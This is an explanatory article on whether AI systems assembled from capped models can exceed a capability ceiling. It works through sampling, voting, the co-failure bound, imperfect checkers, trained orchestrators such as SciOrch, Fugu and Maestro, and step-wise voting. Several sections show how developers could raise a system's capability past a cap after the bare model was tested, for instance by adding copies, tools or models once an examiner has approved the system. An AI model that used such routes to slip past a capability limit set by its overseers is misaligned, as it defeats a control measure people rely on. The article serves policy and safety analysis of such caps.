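# Can AI systems built from capped models exceed the cap?

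## Models, composite systems and what it means to exceed a ceiling

A capability ceiling is a proposed limit on how capable an artificial intelligence may become, usually at or near the level of a skilled human. The idea is fairly simple for a single trained model, which is tested and held back if it scores above the limit. But most AI in use is more than a model. Developers add software that lets the model run programs, search documents, keep notes and pass work to other copies of itself, and the combined system can do things that the model alone cannot.

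Suppose examiners test a model on mathematics and find it no better than a skilled mathematician, so it passes. A company then runs a thousand copies of it. Each copy can write and run code, and each submits its work to a proof checker, a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Most attempts fail, and the company keeps only those the checker accepts. All the copies have the same weights (the numbers that training produced) as the tested model, so none of them exceeds the ceiling. Whether the whole system of copies, code and checker exceeds it depends on how "exceed" is defined.

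People propose ceilings mainly to allow more time for alignment, the unfinished work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If capability advances faster than alignment, developers may end up with systems too strong to correct. The physicist Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that autonomous, general AI beyond human level would be inherently uncontrollable, and asks governments to cap the computation used to train AI and to run it. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits in November 2026, measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Of these proposals, Aguirre's cap on running AI would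 most directly restrict the company with a thousand copies.

### From a model to a composite system

A model is a trained neural network with fixed weights. A language model takes in text and returns text, and on its own it retains nothing between calls. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, writes the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply and determines what happens next.

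A tool is a program that the scaffold runs at the model's request. The model writes the request in an agreed format, and the scaffold recognises it, runs the program and pastes the result into the next prompt. Retrieval works similarly, but the scaffold searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages, which gives the model facts that its weights may lack. An agent is a model together with a loop in which the scaffold repeats this cycle, so that the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Orchestration means assigning work to several model calls or agents and combining what they return. A composite system is one or more models together with their scaffold, tools, memory and connections, working as one unit. A component ceiling is a limit that each model in the system individually stays within.

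A composite system need not be a crowd. One copy of the mathematics model with one code interpreter already qualifies.

The practice of studying the whole system goes back to a 2024 essay by Zaharia and colleagues, "The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems", on the blog of the Berkeley AI research group. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey, traces the term "compound AI systems" to that essay, which said that better results were increasingly coming from such systems rather than from language models working alone. The essay defines the term broadly. As *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) reports it, a compound system tackles AI tasks "using multiple interacting components", whereas a model is a single statistical object, such as a network that predicts the next piece of text.

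Later papers narrowed the definition in different ways. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a compound system as a graph in which each node is a module, each arrow carries one module's output to another as input, and no path leads back to its start. This fits a fixed pipeline, such as one in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it once, but not an agent that repeats steps until its task is done. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* defines a compound system by its purpose, as one meant for tasks that "exceed the capabilities of standalone LLMs". That is a fair description of why engineers build these systems, but it assumes the answer to whether composites outperform their parts.

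### A formal definition

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems more exactly. It defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω) and each agent within it as (Φ, 𝒜, M, π). In the paper's experiments, teams of agents performed anywhere from 70% worse to 81% better than a single agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mathematics case |
|---|---|---|
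| A | The set of agents, of which there must be at least one | The thousand copies, each in its own loop |
| E | The environment that the agents share, which returns a result for each action | The code interpreter and the proof checker |
| C | The communication topology: which agents can send messages to which | Every copy reports to one collecting program and to no other copy |
| Ω | The orchestration policy: how to combine outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule an agent, what memory lasts between rounds, when to stop | Keep any proof that the checker accepts |
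| Φ | An agent's reasoning policy, typically a language model | The model that passed the test |
| 𝒜 | The actions open to an agent, meaning its tools and their permitted settings | Run code, submit a proof |
| M | An agent's internal memory | Its notes on failed attempts |
| π | The decision function, which maps the history so far to the next action | The copy's choice of what to try next |

The agent's history starts as the task statement. At each step, π turns the history into an action, E returns an observation, and the scaffold adds both to the history. When the history becomes too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold shortens it.

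Kim and colleagues call a system single-agent if A contains one agent, however many tools that agent has and however often it reviews its own work. If A contains more than one agent, C matters. In their *independent* arrangement, the agents send results to a collector and never message each other. In the *centralized* arrangement, they exchange messages only with an orchestrator. In the *decentralized* arrangement, every agent can message every other agent. The *hybrid* arrangement has an orchestrator and some direct links between agents.

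The difficulty with a component ceiling is that a test of the bare model examines only Φ. After the test, the company can leave Φ untouched and still change every other entry in the table. It can raise the number of agents from one to a thousand, add a tool to 𝒜, connect E to a better checker or rewrite Ω.

### What "exceeding the ceiling" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and it helps to give them names.

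A *gain* occurs when the system scores above its best component. Papers on multi-agent systems usually report this or a comparison close to it. A *breach* occurs when the system passes the level the ceiling was meant to enforce, such as that of a skilled human. *New reach* occurs when the system does something no component would do in any number of attempts.

An invented example shows how they differ. A test has 100 problems, and the ceiling is set at 80, the number a skilled human solves. A model always solves 50 of the problems, solves another 20 on half of its attempts, and never solves the remaining 30. Its average score on a single attempt is 50 + 10 = 60, well under the ceiling. A scaffold then runs the model five times on each problem, with a checker that always recognises a right answer. On the 20 uncertain problems, the chance that all five attempts fail is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so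 the system solves 20 × 31/32 ≈ 19.4 of them on average, which gives it an expected score of 69.4.

This gain of more than nine points is not a breach, because 69.4 is below 80. It is not new reach either, because the model itself produced every correct answer and would sometimes have done so in a single attempt.

Small changes to the example produce the other outcomes. If the skilled human solves only 65 problems and the ceiling drops to match, the same system at 69.4 is in breach, still without new reach. If the ceiling stays at 80 and a code interpreter lets the model solve 6 of the 30 problems it never solved before, the score rises to about 75.4, which is new reach without a breach. When every component is at or below the ceiling, any system above the ceiling has also outscored its best component, so a breach always involves a gain. But a system can gain without a breach, so a report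 that a team of models beat its strongest member is not by itself evidence that the team exceeded the ceiling.

A language model picks each piece of text by chance from a list of candidates. Unless the developer trims that list, every candidate has a nonzero probability, so in principle a model given enough attempts will write out any proof short enough to fit in its output. In the definition of new reach, "in any number of attempts" therefore has to mean any number that somebody could pay for, and somebody also has to be able to identify the correct attempt.

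In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe something close to new reach. They suggest that observers might notice general intelligence emerging from a network of lesser agents when the network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that groups of agents could have capabilities "far superior to the mere sum of their parts". This is a conjecture about future systems, and the phrase could refer to a gain, a breach or new reach.

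### Uneven capabilities

So far the ceiling has been a single number, but real models are uneven across tasks. Tomašev and colleagues call the landscape of AI skills "patchy", meaning that the same model can reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. People are uneven too, and Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level AI" for this reason, asking which humans it refers to and at which capabilities. To account for this unevenness, the ceiling should be a profile, a list of limits for different kinds of task. A model may be at the limit for one kind of task and far below it for another, and a composite can fill those gaps.

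Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and writes the summary, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. They say the group can do financial analysis although no single member can. That claim depends heavily on what counts as a member. The agents differ partly in their tools, and all four could run on the same model. A single agent with the search engine, document parser and code interpreter might well produce the report by itself.

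*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms staffed by people and AI, gives a cleaner example because the difference lies in the workers themselves. A coder has skill 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Output depends on the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is low if either skill is low. For either specialist alone, it is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. As a team they average 5 in each skill, so their harmonic mean is 5, nearly three times as high, although neither worker has improved at anything.

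The gain depends on the choice of formula. Under an ordinary average, the coder alone scores (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and so do the writer and the pair, so there is no gain. Gap-filling therefore helps when a job needs several skills at once and the weakest one limits the result, as with software that needs both working code and readable documentation. It also requires members with different gaps. Two coders have the same average profile as one, so their competence stays at 1.8, and the same is true of a company that runs a thousand identical copies of one model. Imas and colleagues likewise observe that copies of an AI model have overlapping strengths and weaknesses, while people differ in theirs.

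Whether the pair exceeds a ceiling depends on how the ceiling is defined. If the ceiling is 2 for overall competence, each specialist is within it, but the pair easily exceeds it. If the ceiling is 9 for each separate skill, both the specialists and the pair are within it. Even if the pair sends all coding to the coder and all writing to the writer, it only reaches 9 on each, because combining specialists removes weaknesses without raising the best skill in the group.

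Some skills hardly show when a worker is alone. The same economy contains coordinators, who have skill 1 at both tasks and come last on any solo test. Adding two of them to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, because they help the others work together. The figures are assumed, but a ceiling set by testing models one at a time could miss this kind of skill.

### Composing and eliciting

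A scaffold can raise a score by composing, which means adding something the model lacked, such as a document, the result of a calculation or a second model's skill. It can also raise a score by elicitation, which means using a better prompt or more time to draw out something the model could already do. The difference matters for a ceiling because a gain from elicitation suggests that the original test understated the model's ability.

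Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, leans towards elicitation in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He holds that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a network to predict text. If so, limiting the trained network would also largely limit the systems built from it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put more weight on what happens after training. They describe "non-model gains", improvements that do not come from a better base model, and sort them by origin: more computing at the time of use, better scaffolds and tools, and access to restricted assets such as classified data.

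Their examples range from elicitation to addition. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models after researchers had it generate many solutions and merge them repeatedly. That looks like elicitation, since the model received nothing from outside. Supplying undisclosed software flaws from a government's files would plainly be an addition. Google's Big Sleep, which paired a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown flaw in real software, falls somewhere between the two. The debugger supplied facts about the program that no model's weights contained, while the model directed the search. The checker in the 100-problem example is just as hard to classify, because the score rose by nine points even though the checker only judged answers.

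The two sources of improvement also interact. Goemans and colleagues note that elaborate scaffolds can help more when the underlying model is better. If a scaffold adds 5 points to a weak model and 30 to a strong one, there is no single correct way to divide credit for the 30 points between the scaffold and the stronger model.

The boundary between model and system also shifts over time. Users once had to prompt language models to reason step by step; developers then trained models to do it unprompted. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore recommends watching the communities that build compound systems for early signs of what future models will do. Experts also disagree about where the boundary lies. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* puts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) on the model's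 side, while Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use among the gains from systems.

They also call a model's absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target", because finding it would mean trying every scaffold and every budget. They would have developers ask instead what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. An examiner who asks this has to say which tools, how many copies of the model and how much computing the test allowed, so the test covers much more than the model itself.

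## Choosing and voting among several models' answers

The simplest composite systems collect several answers to a question and return one of them. Any method that works this way is a selection policy. Common kinds are repeated sampling, voting, routing and cascades. A member model wrote every answer these methods return, so they can produce a gain or a breach, but not new reach. How much they can gain depends mostly on how often the members fail on the same questions.

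### Repeated sampling

The scaffold sends one model the same question k times, and a person or a program then chooses among the attempts. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10% chance per attempt reaches 65.1% coverage in ten attempts and 99.5% in fifty.

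The formula applies to one question at a time, so using a test average in it gives misleading results. For example, two models might both average 50%. If one has a 50% chance of solving each question, five attempts raise its coverage to 96.9%. If the other always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

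### Voting and the jury theorem

In a vote, each member answers once and the scaffold returns the most common answer. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more voters are added. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and its accuracy falls towards zero.

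If three models are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority vote is right on 78.4%. Five such models reach 83.7% and eleven reach 92.2%. A perfect chooser, which always picks a right answer if there is one, fails only when all three models are wrong. That happens on 0.3³ = 2.7% of questions, so it scores 97.3%. Under a 75% cap, each model would comply, but a majority vote among three of them would exceed it.

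This argument is weakest in assuming that models err independently. Models learn from overlapping data, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, cites a 2025 survey of more than 350 models in which Elliot Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were substantially correlated, and more strongly among accurate models and models from the same provider. In Chen's own measurements on a mix of standard tests, the correlation between two models' errors was also higher within a provider's family, averaging 0.53, than across families, where it averaged 0.46.

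Voting among several attempts by one model, known as self-consistency, has the same problem to a greater degree. *SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 240 hard science questions with images. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 38.3% to 46.3%, but the stronger GPT-5.4 gained only 0.4 points (one question) at 5.9 times the cost.

The scaffold can also give better models more votes. *OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) weights each model in proportion to its past accuracy raised to a power κ. At κ = 0 every model counts equally, and as κ grows the result depends more and more on the best model, until the other votes no longer matter. With seven small models, moving from the best equal-weight rule to the best weighted one raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 39.1% to 43.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.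 On MATH-500 the best rule came close to following the strongest model, so the other models had little influence. Developers can also hold a vote on each step of a long task instead of on its final answer.

### Routing and cascades

A router predicts which model will answer a question best and sends the question only to that model. The system then generates one answer instead of many, but the router has to choose without seeing any answers.

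A cascade first sends each question to a cheap model. The scaffold estimates a confidence score for the answer, returns the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a stronger model. In Chen's version, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the confidence score was the level of agreement among the five answers. When agreement was low, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. On questions not used for tuning, this cascade scored 11.4 points higher than a system that cost the same but chose at random which questions to pass to the stronger model.

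That comparison is about cost. Opus 4.8 alone scored 92.1%, against 74.8% for the small model, and a cascade can beat its stronger member only by keeping the small model's right answers on questions the stronger one would get wrong. In practice a cascade is mostly a way to save money, though a system under a cap on computing could use the savings for more attempts.

### The co-failure bound

No method that selects from a pool of models' answers can score above 1 − β, where β, the co-failure rate, is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. On those questions, any answer the method selects is wrong. A method that selects a correct answer whenever there is one scores exactly 1 − β. For example, if three models all fail on the same 15% of questions, no vote, router or cascade over their answers can score above 85%.

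Researchers who combined simpler classifiers knew this limit before language models existed, and Chen does not claim it as new. The largest possible gain over the best member equals the share of questions that member gets wrong, minus β, so a small β leaves plenty of room unless the best member is already close to the limit. The limit is also useful in practice because anyone can estimate β from one set of graded answers. An examiner could use that estimate to bound the accuracy of every router, vote and cascade over a given pool without building any of them, though the bound would hold only for questions of the same kind. The examiner would also have to estimate β again if the company added models or attempts, since either can lower it.

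Developers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, because they believe a low average means the models are diverse enough for combining them to help. Pairwise figures do not determine β for three or more models. The invented pools below show why. Each has three models answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Questions on which... | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| all three models are right | 55 | 40 |
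| exactly one is wrong | 0 | 45 (15 for each model) |
| exactly two are wrong | 45 (15 for each pair) | 0 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 15 |
| **Score of a perfect chooser** | 100 | 85 |
| **Score of a majority vote** | 55 | 85 |

In both pools, every model is wrong on 30 questions and every pair is wrong together on 15, so the pairwise correlations are identical, at about 0.29. Yet a perfect chooser scores 100 with one pool and 85 with the other. In pool A, the vote does worse than any single model even though each is right 70% of the time, which means Condorcet's result does not hold for errors arranged this way.

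The gap between pairwise figures and β matters more in large pools. Chen's model assumes that all models fail together on a share π of questions, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. With m models, β = π + (1 − π)a^m. If π is 5% and a is 20%, β is 5.8% with three models and 5.0% with ten. Adding more models shrinks the second term to almost zero but does not change π, so a company with a thousand models would have almost no advantage over a company with ten.

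### Measuring how often models fail together

Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open models. The pool was smaller on some tests, partly because of the budget. A program graded the answers on the three tests below.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Every model wrong (β) | Limit for any chooser |
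|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Programming contest problems | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | none found | close to 100% |

Guessing explains much of the third result. With four options per question and dozens of models, at least one will usually pick the right answer by chance. Chen tested this by removing the options and asking for free-text answers, which a panel of five language models graded. On the 79 questions that the panel fully judged, β rose from about zero to 12.7%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% on the material common to both formats. Since the underlying science was the same, the near-zero β came from the multiple-choice format.

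These rates rest on few questions. Every model failed on 17 questions in MATH-500 (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), 5 in programming (2.6% to 17.6%) and 10 in free-response science (6.2% to 22.0%). The MATH-500 rate of 5.2% is also probably too high for the models themselves. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 97.3% on the full test for its R1 model in January 2025, which is higher than Chen's limit for 67 models combined. Something in Chen's set-up, perhaps the grading program or a cap on answer length, probably caused all the models to be marked wrong on some questions they could have got right, and those count towards β just as real failures do. The bound itself is a theorem and holds regardless.

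Pairwise correlations gave a poor estimate of β, as the theory predicts. For MATH-500, they implied a β of 2.1%, but the measured value was 5.2%. The estimate was accurate for pairs of models but fell further below the measured value as the pool grew.

### How close real choosers come

The bound describes a chooser that never errs, and real ones do much worse. Chen trained or prompted four routers for a pool of 15 models on a mix of fairly easy tests, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect chooser would have scored 96.7%. The first router, which used the words in each question, captured 9% of the gap between those scores, with a margin of error that easily included zero. Two more elaborate routers scored below the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths and sent every question to the best model. Chen concludes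 that a question's wording holds little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. The evidence covers only this easy mix, which left little room for improvement.

Voting did no better. Chen tested majority voting in all 455 possible trios of the 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on the easy mix. Two weaker models often outvoted a strong one.

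Zhang and Yao found a similar gap with their seven small models. On MATH-500, a perfect chooser would have scored 85.4%, while the best real rule scored 79.4%. On GPQA, the figures were 78.5% and 43.3%. Much of the GPQA gap is probably luck rather than unused ability, because the questions normally have four options, and seven models guessing at random would include the right answer 86.7% of the time. Adding models kept raising coverage, but the accuracy of the real rules usually peaked at three or four models, because each added model also contributed wrong answers that looked well supported.

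### Checkers that make mistakes

Repeated sampling can avoid the weakness of routers and votes if a checker tests each answer. With a checker that never passes a wrong answer, the system can solve any problem for which at least one sampled answer is correct. A proof assistant should be this reliable for formal proofs, but most checkers are less so. A program's test suite, for example, tries only some of the possible inputs.

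Suppose a checker passes every right answer and also a share f of wrong ones, and the scaffold resamples until something passes. The answer it returns is then right with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f).

If a model is right on 20% of attempts and the checker passes 10% of wrong answers, the share of passing answers that are right is 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or 71.4%. The number of attempts, k, does not appear in the formula, so more attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is right. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time would beat this system with one unchecked attempt. The limit is tightest on hard questions, where resampling is most tempting. If the model is right on only 1% of attempts, the same checker gives passing answers that are right 9.2% of the time.

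Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) and tested it on programming problems. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no amount of resampling could let them match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When a wrong answer counted as worse than no answer, the best number of attempts was typically below ten. Chen's cascade provides newer evidence on the same weakness. Its lead over random escalation shrank from 12.1 points to 1.2 as Chen added noise to the confidence score until it was nearly worthless.

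A ceiling therefore needs to account for the checker as much as the number of copies. In the example, cutting f from 10% to 1% raises the system from 71.4% to 96.2% with the same model.

### Systems that write a new answer

The co-failure bound covers only systems that return a member's answer unchanged. A model that reads the others' answers and writes its own can be right even when all of them were wrong. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which models had to work out the outcome of a position in the computer game *Heroes of Might & Magic III*. Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged a defence statistic and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule, so both answers were wrong and no method of choosing between them could have succeeded. A second call to Gemini, which saw both attempts, combined the sound parts of each and got the right answer. Gemini might have solved the question alone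 on another attempt, so the example doesn't show that combining answers lets a system solve problems its members can't.

Mixture-of-Agents, which Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known early design. Several models answer, the next layer of models reads those answers and writes new ones, and a fixed model writes the final reply. A team of openly available models combined this way outscored GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, on a test where a language model judged the quality of chat replies. Each model in the team was weaker than GPT-4o, but the team used many more model calls.

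In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues replied with Self-MoA, which gives the final step repeated samples from the single best model instead of answers from several models. It often did better than mixing different models. They argued that weaker models lower the quality of the answers being combined by more than their variety adds, so mixing helps only when the models are of similar quality.

Chen tested that condition with six models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average, and did better in all 60 splits of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between repeated samples of one model. On MATH-500 the lead was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Combining different models of similar accuracy therefore seems to help, but only by a few points.

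### Trained orchestrators

In the designs described so far, a person chooses which models answer and which combine the answers. Several groups in 2026 instead trained a small model to make those choices. In each group's headline results, a team of models beats a leading single model, but the comparisons differ in ways that matter for whether capped models can together exceed the cap.

| System | Result against a single model | Was the beaten model in the pool? | Were budgets matched? |
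|---|---|---|---|
| SciOrch | 56.66% v 52.92% (Gemini 3 Pro), 240 science questions | Yes | No: $10.42 v $5.97 |
| Fugu-Ultra, June 2026 | 73.7% v 69.2% (Claude Opus 4.8), software repair | Yes | No |
| Fugu Ultra v2, September 2026 | 48.3 v 29.5 (Claude Fable 5), reading charts | No | No |
| Maestro | 70.1% v 69.3% (GPT-5), average of ten image tests | No | No cost comparison |

**SciOrch.** Guo and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to direct 16 commercial models. At each step, it either chooses one of them to handle part of the question or submits a final answer. The researchers trained it with tree search. The model tried different delegations from the same point in a problem, and they rewarded those that led to right answers more often than the alternatives.

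The lead of 3.74 points over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to nine questions and comes from a single run. Over five runs SciOrch averaged 55.17%, which cuts the lead to 2.25 points, or about five questions. The test also favoured combining models, because 94 of the 240 questions came from a set filtered to keep only those that at least one of five leading models had answered correctly. That filter removes most questions that all the models would get wrong.

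SciOrch cost 75% more to run than one pass of Gemini 3 Pro, but the extra spending alone does not explain its gain, because Gemini with self-consistency cost more than SciOrch, at $14.36, and reached only 53.33%. Access to good models is not enough either, since an untrained version of the orchestrator with the same pool of models scored 40.0%, well below Gemini by itself. These results do not show weak models beating a stronger one, because Gemini 3 Pro was in the pool.

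**Fugu.** Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, first released its orchestrator in June 2026, in two versions. The basic version, Fugu, picks one worker at each turn. Sakana AI first ran every worker several times on questions with known answers and trained Fugu to predict which would score best. It then adjusted Fugu by trial and error on long coding tasks, rewarding it only when the task was completed. Given a single question, Fugu simply routes it to one worker. On a long task, Fugu can switch workers between turns, for example by having GPT-5.5 write a program and Opus 4.8 debug it, so the result may be something no single worker would have produced.

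Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a worker, its instructions and which earlier results it may see. The training reward was 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a valid plan with a wrong answer and 0 for a plan that the software could not read.

In June, Fugu-Ultra scored above Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which were in its pool, on seven of eleven tests. It tied for the lead on one and trailed at least one of them on three. Some leads were tiny, such as 50.0% against 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions. Most of the rival scores came from the models' makers or from public leaderboards, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. On one programming test, Sakana AI fixed a fault in the grading software that had rejected some correct programs, then compared its result with scores that another organisation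 had measured.

Sakana AI itself ran one closer comparison, in which each system used the same scaffold and spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Over three runs each, Fugu-Ultra averaged an error score of 0.9774 and the best single model averaged 0.9781. That difference is well within the spread between runs.

The later versions are more relevant to whether a system can exceed the limits of its component models. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that the July update beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning without having that model in its pool. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), published in September, reports the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, with a pool that excluded Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One of those five tests is the company's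 own.

If every part was weaker than Fable 5, a cap set just below Fable 5 would have allowed all of them, and the system would still have exceeded the cap. However, Sakana AI's announcement names the models it left out but not the ones it used, so one of those it used may already have beaten Fable 5 on some of these tests. The company also compares prices per token (a short piece of text) without saying how many tokens each system used. Fugu Ultra costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, but a buyer can't work out the cost of a finished task from these prices alone.

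*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a system of small models beating a large one. Its 4-billion-parameter orchestrator directs five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, several of them specialists in subjects such as charts or medicine. At each step, the orchestrator chooses a model and a "skill", a set of instructions and tools for one type of problem. On ten tests of reasoning about images, the system averaged 70.1%, against 69.3% for GPT-5 and 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models of 2025.

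Maestro's average lead over GPT-5 was uneven across the ten tests. It won on seven, by as much as 15.5 points on VStar, which asks about small details in pictures. It lost on the other three, including by 18.1 points on MathVision, the hardest mathematics in the set. One of Maestro's small models beat GPT-5 on VStar even without orchestration, scoring 77.0% against 72.5%. Much of Maestro's lead therefore comes from combining models with different strengths, since it can send each question to a specialist that is good at it.

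Wu and colleagues also trained the orchestrator on data for six of the ten tests. This weakens the result only somewhat, because the orchestrator still leads by an average of 0.5 points on the other four, compared with 0.9 on the six. Removing the specialist models but keeping the skills lowered the average score by 12.1 points, while removing the skills but keeping the models lowered it by 2.7.

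They then added two models and four skills that had not been used in the orchestrator's training, without changing the orchestrator itself. On four further tests, the system's average score rose from 52.7%, just below GPT-5's 53.3%, to 59.5%. A developer could make the same change after an examiner had approved both the orchestrator and the original system.

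## Splitting a long task into steps that can be checked

Voting on finished answers helps little when the same model makes the same mistake every time. Voting on each step can help much more when a task is long but its steps are easy. A model usually fails such a task because of a slip at some step, and another copy doing that step will probably not make the same one.

### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it completes s steps with probability p^s. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 36.6% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

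Suppose three copies, each with a 1% chance of error, do every step independently and the scaffold passes on only the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298. Using more copies reduces this further.

| Votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
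| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74.2% | practically zero |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.0% | 0.005% |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | above 99.99% | 98.8% |

Making the task a thousand times longer raises the number of votes needed per step for about 99% success from five to nine. This requires splitting the task into steps. Five votes on each of 1,000 steps take 5,000 model calls. Repeating the whole task until one attempt was flawless would take about 23 million steps on average, and somebody would still have to recognise the flawless attempt.

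Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews studies of long tasks, finds moderate evidence that one error makes later errors more likely. Voting at each step also helps prevent these later errors, because the next call starts from a corrected result.

The larger problem is errors that the copies share. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance at each step that every copy makes the same mistake. The co-failure bound applies to each step, since no number of votes can correct a mistake that every copy makes. The chance of getting all 1,000 steps of a task right is therefore at most 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

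Voting can fail even when some copies are right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as more samples from one model vote, their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that extra votes make the result less accurate. With 101 votes, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

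### Von Neumann's reliable machines

Early computer designers had a similar problem with vacuum tubes, which sometimes failed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from parts that each misfire with probability ε.

His first design runs three copies of a circuit and feeds their outputs into a majority component, which passes on whichever signal at least two of them carry. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority component can misfire as well, so the error after the vote is

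ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The machine repeats this vote at every stage. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles slightly above ε. With ε at 1%, it stays near 1.03% however many stages follow. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. The 1/6 threshold comes from a simplified argument, but his full proof needed ε below 0.73%.

The design was also impractical, because each additional stage roughly tripled the number of parts. Von Neumann estimated that a calculation 160 stages deep would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe. His second design, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of them carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7% do. It works only if ε is below about 1%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, but a bundle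 of 10,000 malfunctions in only a few out of ten billion.

Both designs depend on faults being independent. Von Neumann also assumed that every part fails at the same constant rate. He called this unrealistic because the rate might vary with a part's inputs, history or surroundings.

His machines needed much of their redundancy because the parts that counted the votes could fail too. A scaffold has a large advantage over them because it counts language models' votes with ordinary software, which almost never miscounts. When the vote is between two answers, the model therefore only has to be right more than half the time.

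### Combining weak learners

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that any weak machine-learning algorithm can be turned into a strong one, and gave a method for doing it. Both kinds of algorithm learn from labelled examples to sort cases into two classes. A weak learner produces a rule only slightly better than guessing, while a strong learner can, with high probability, produce a rule that is right on all but an arbitrarily small share of cases.

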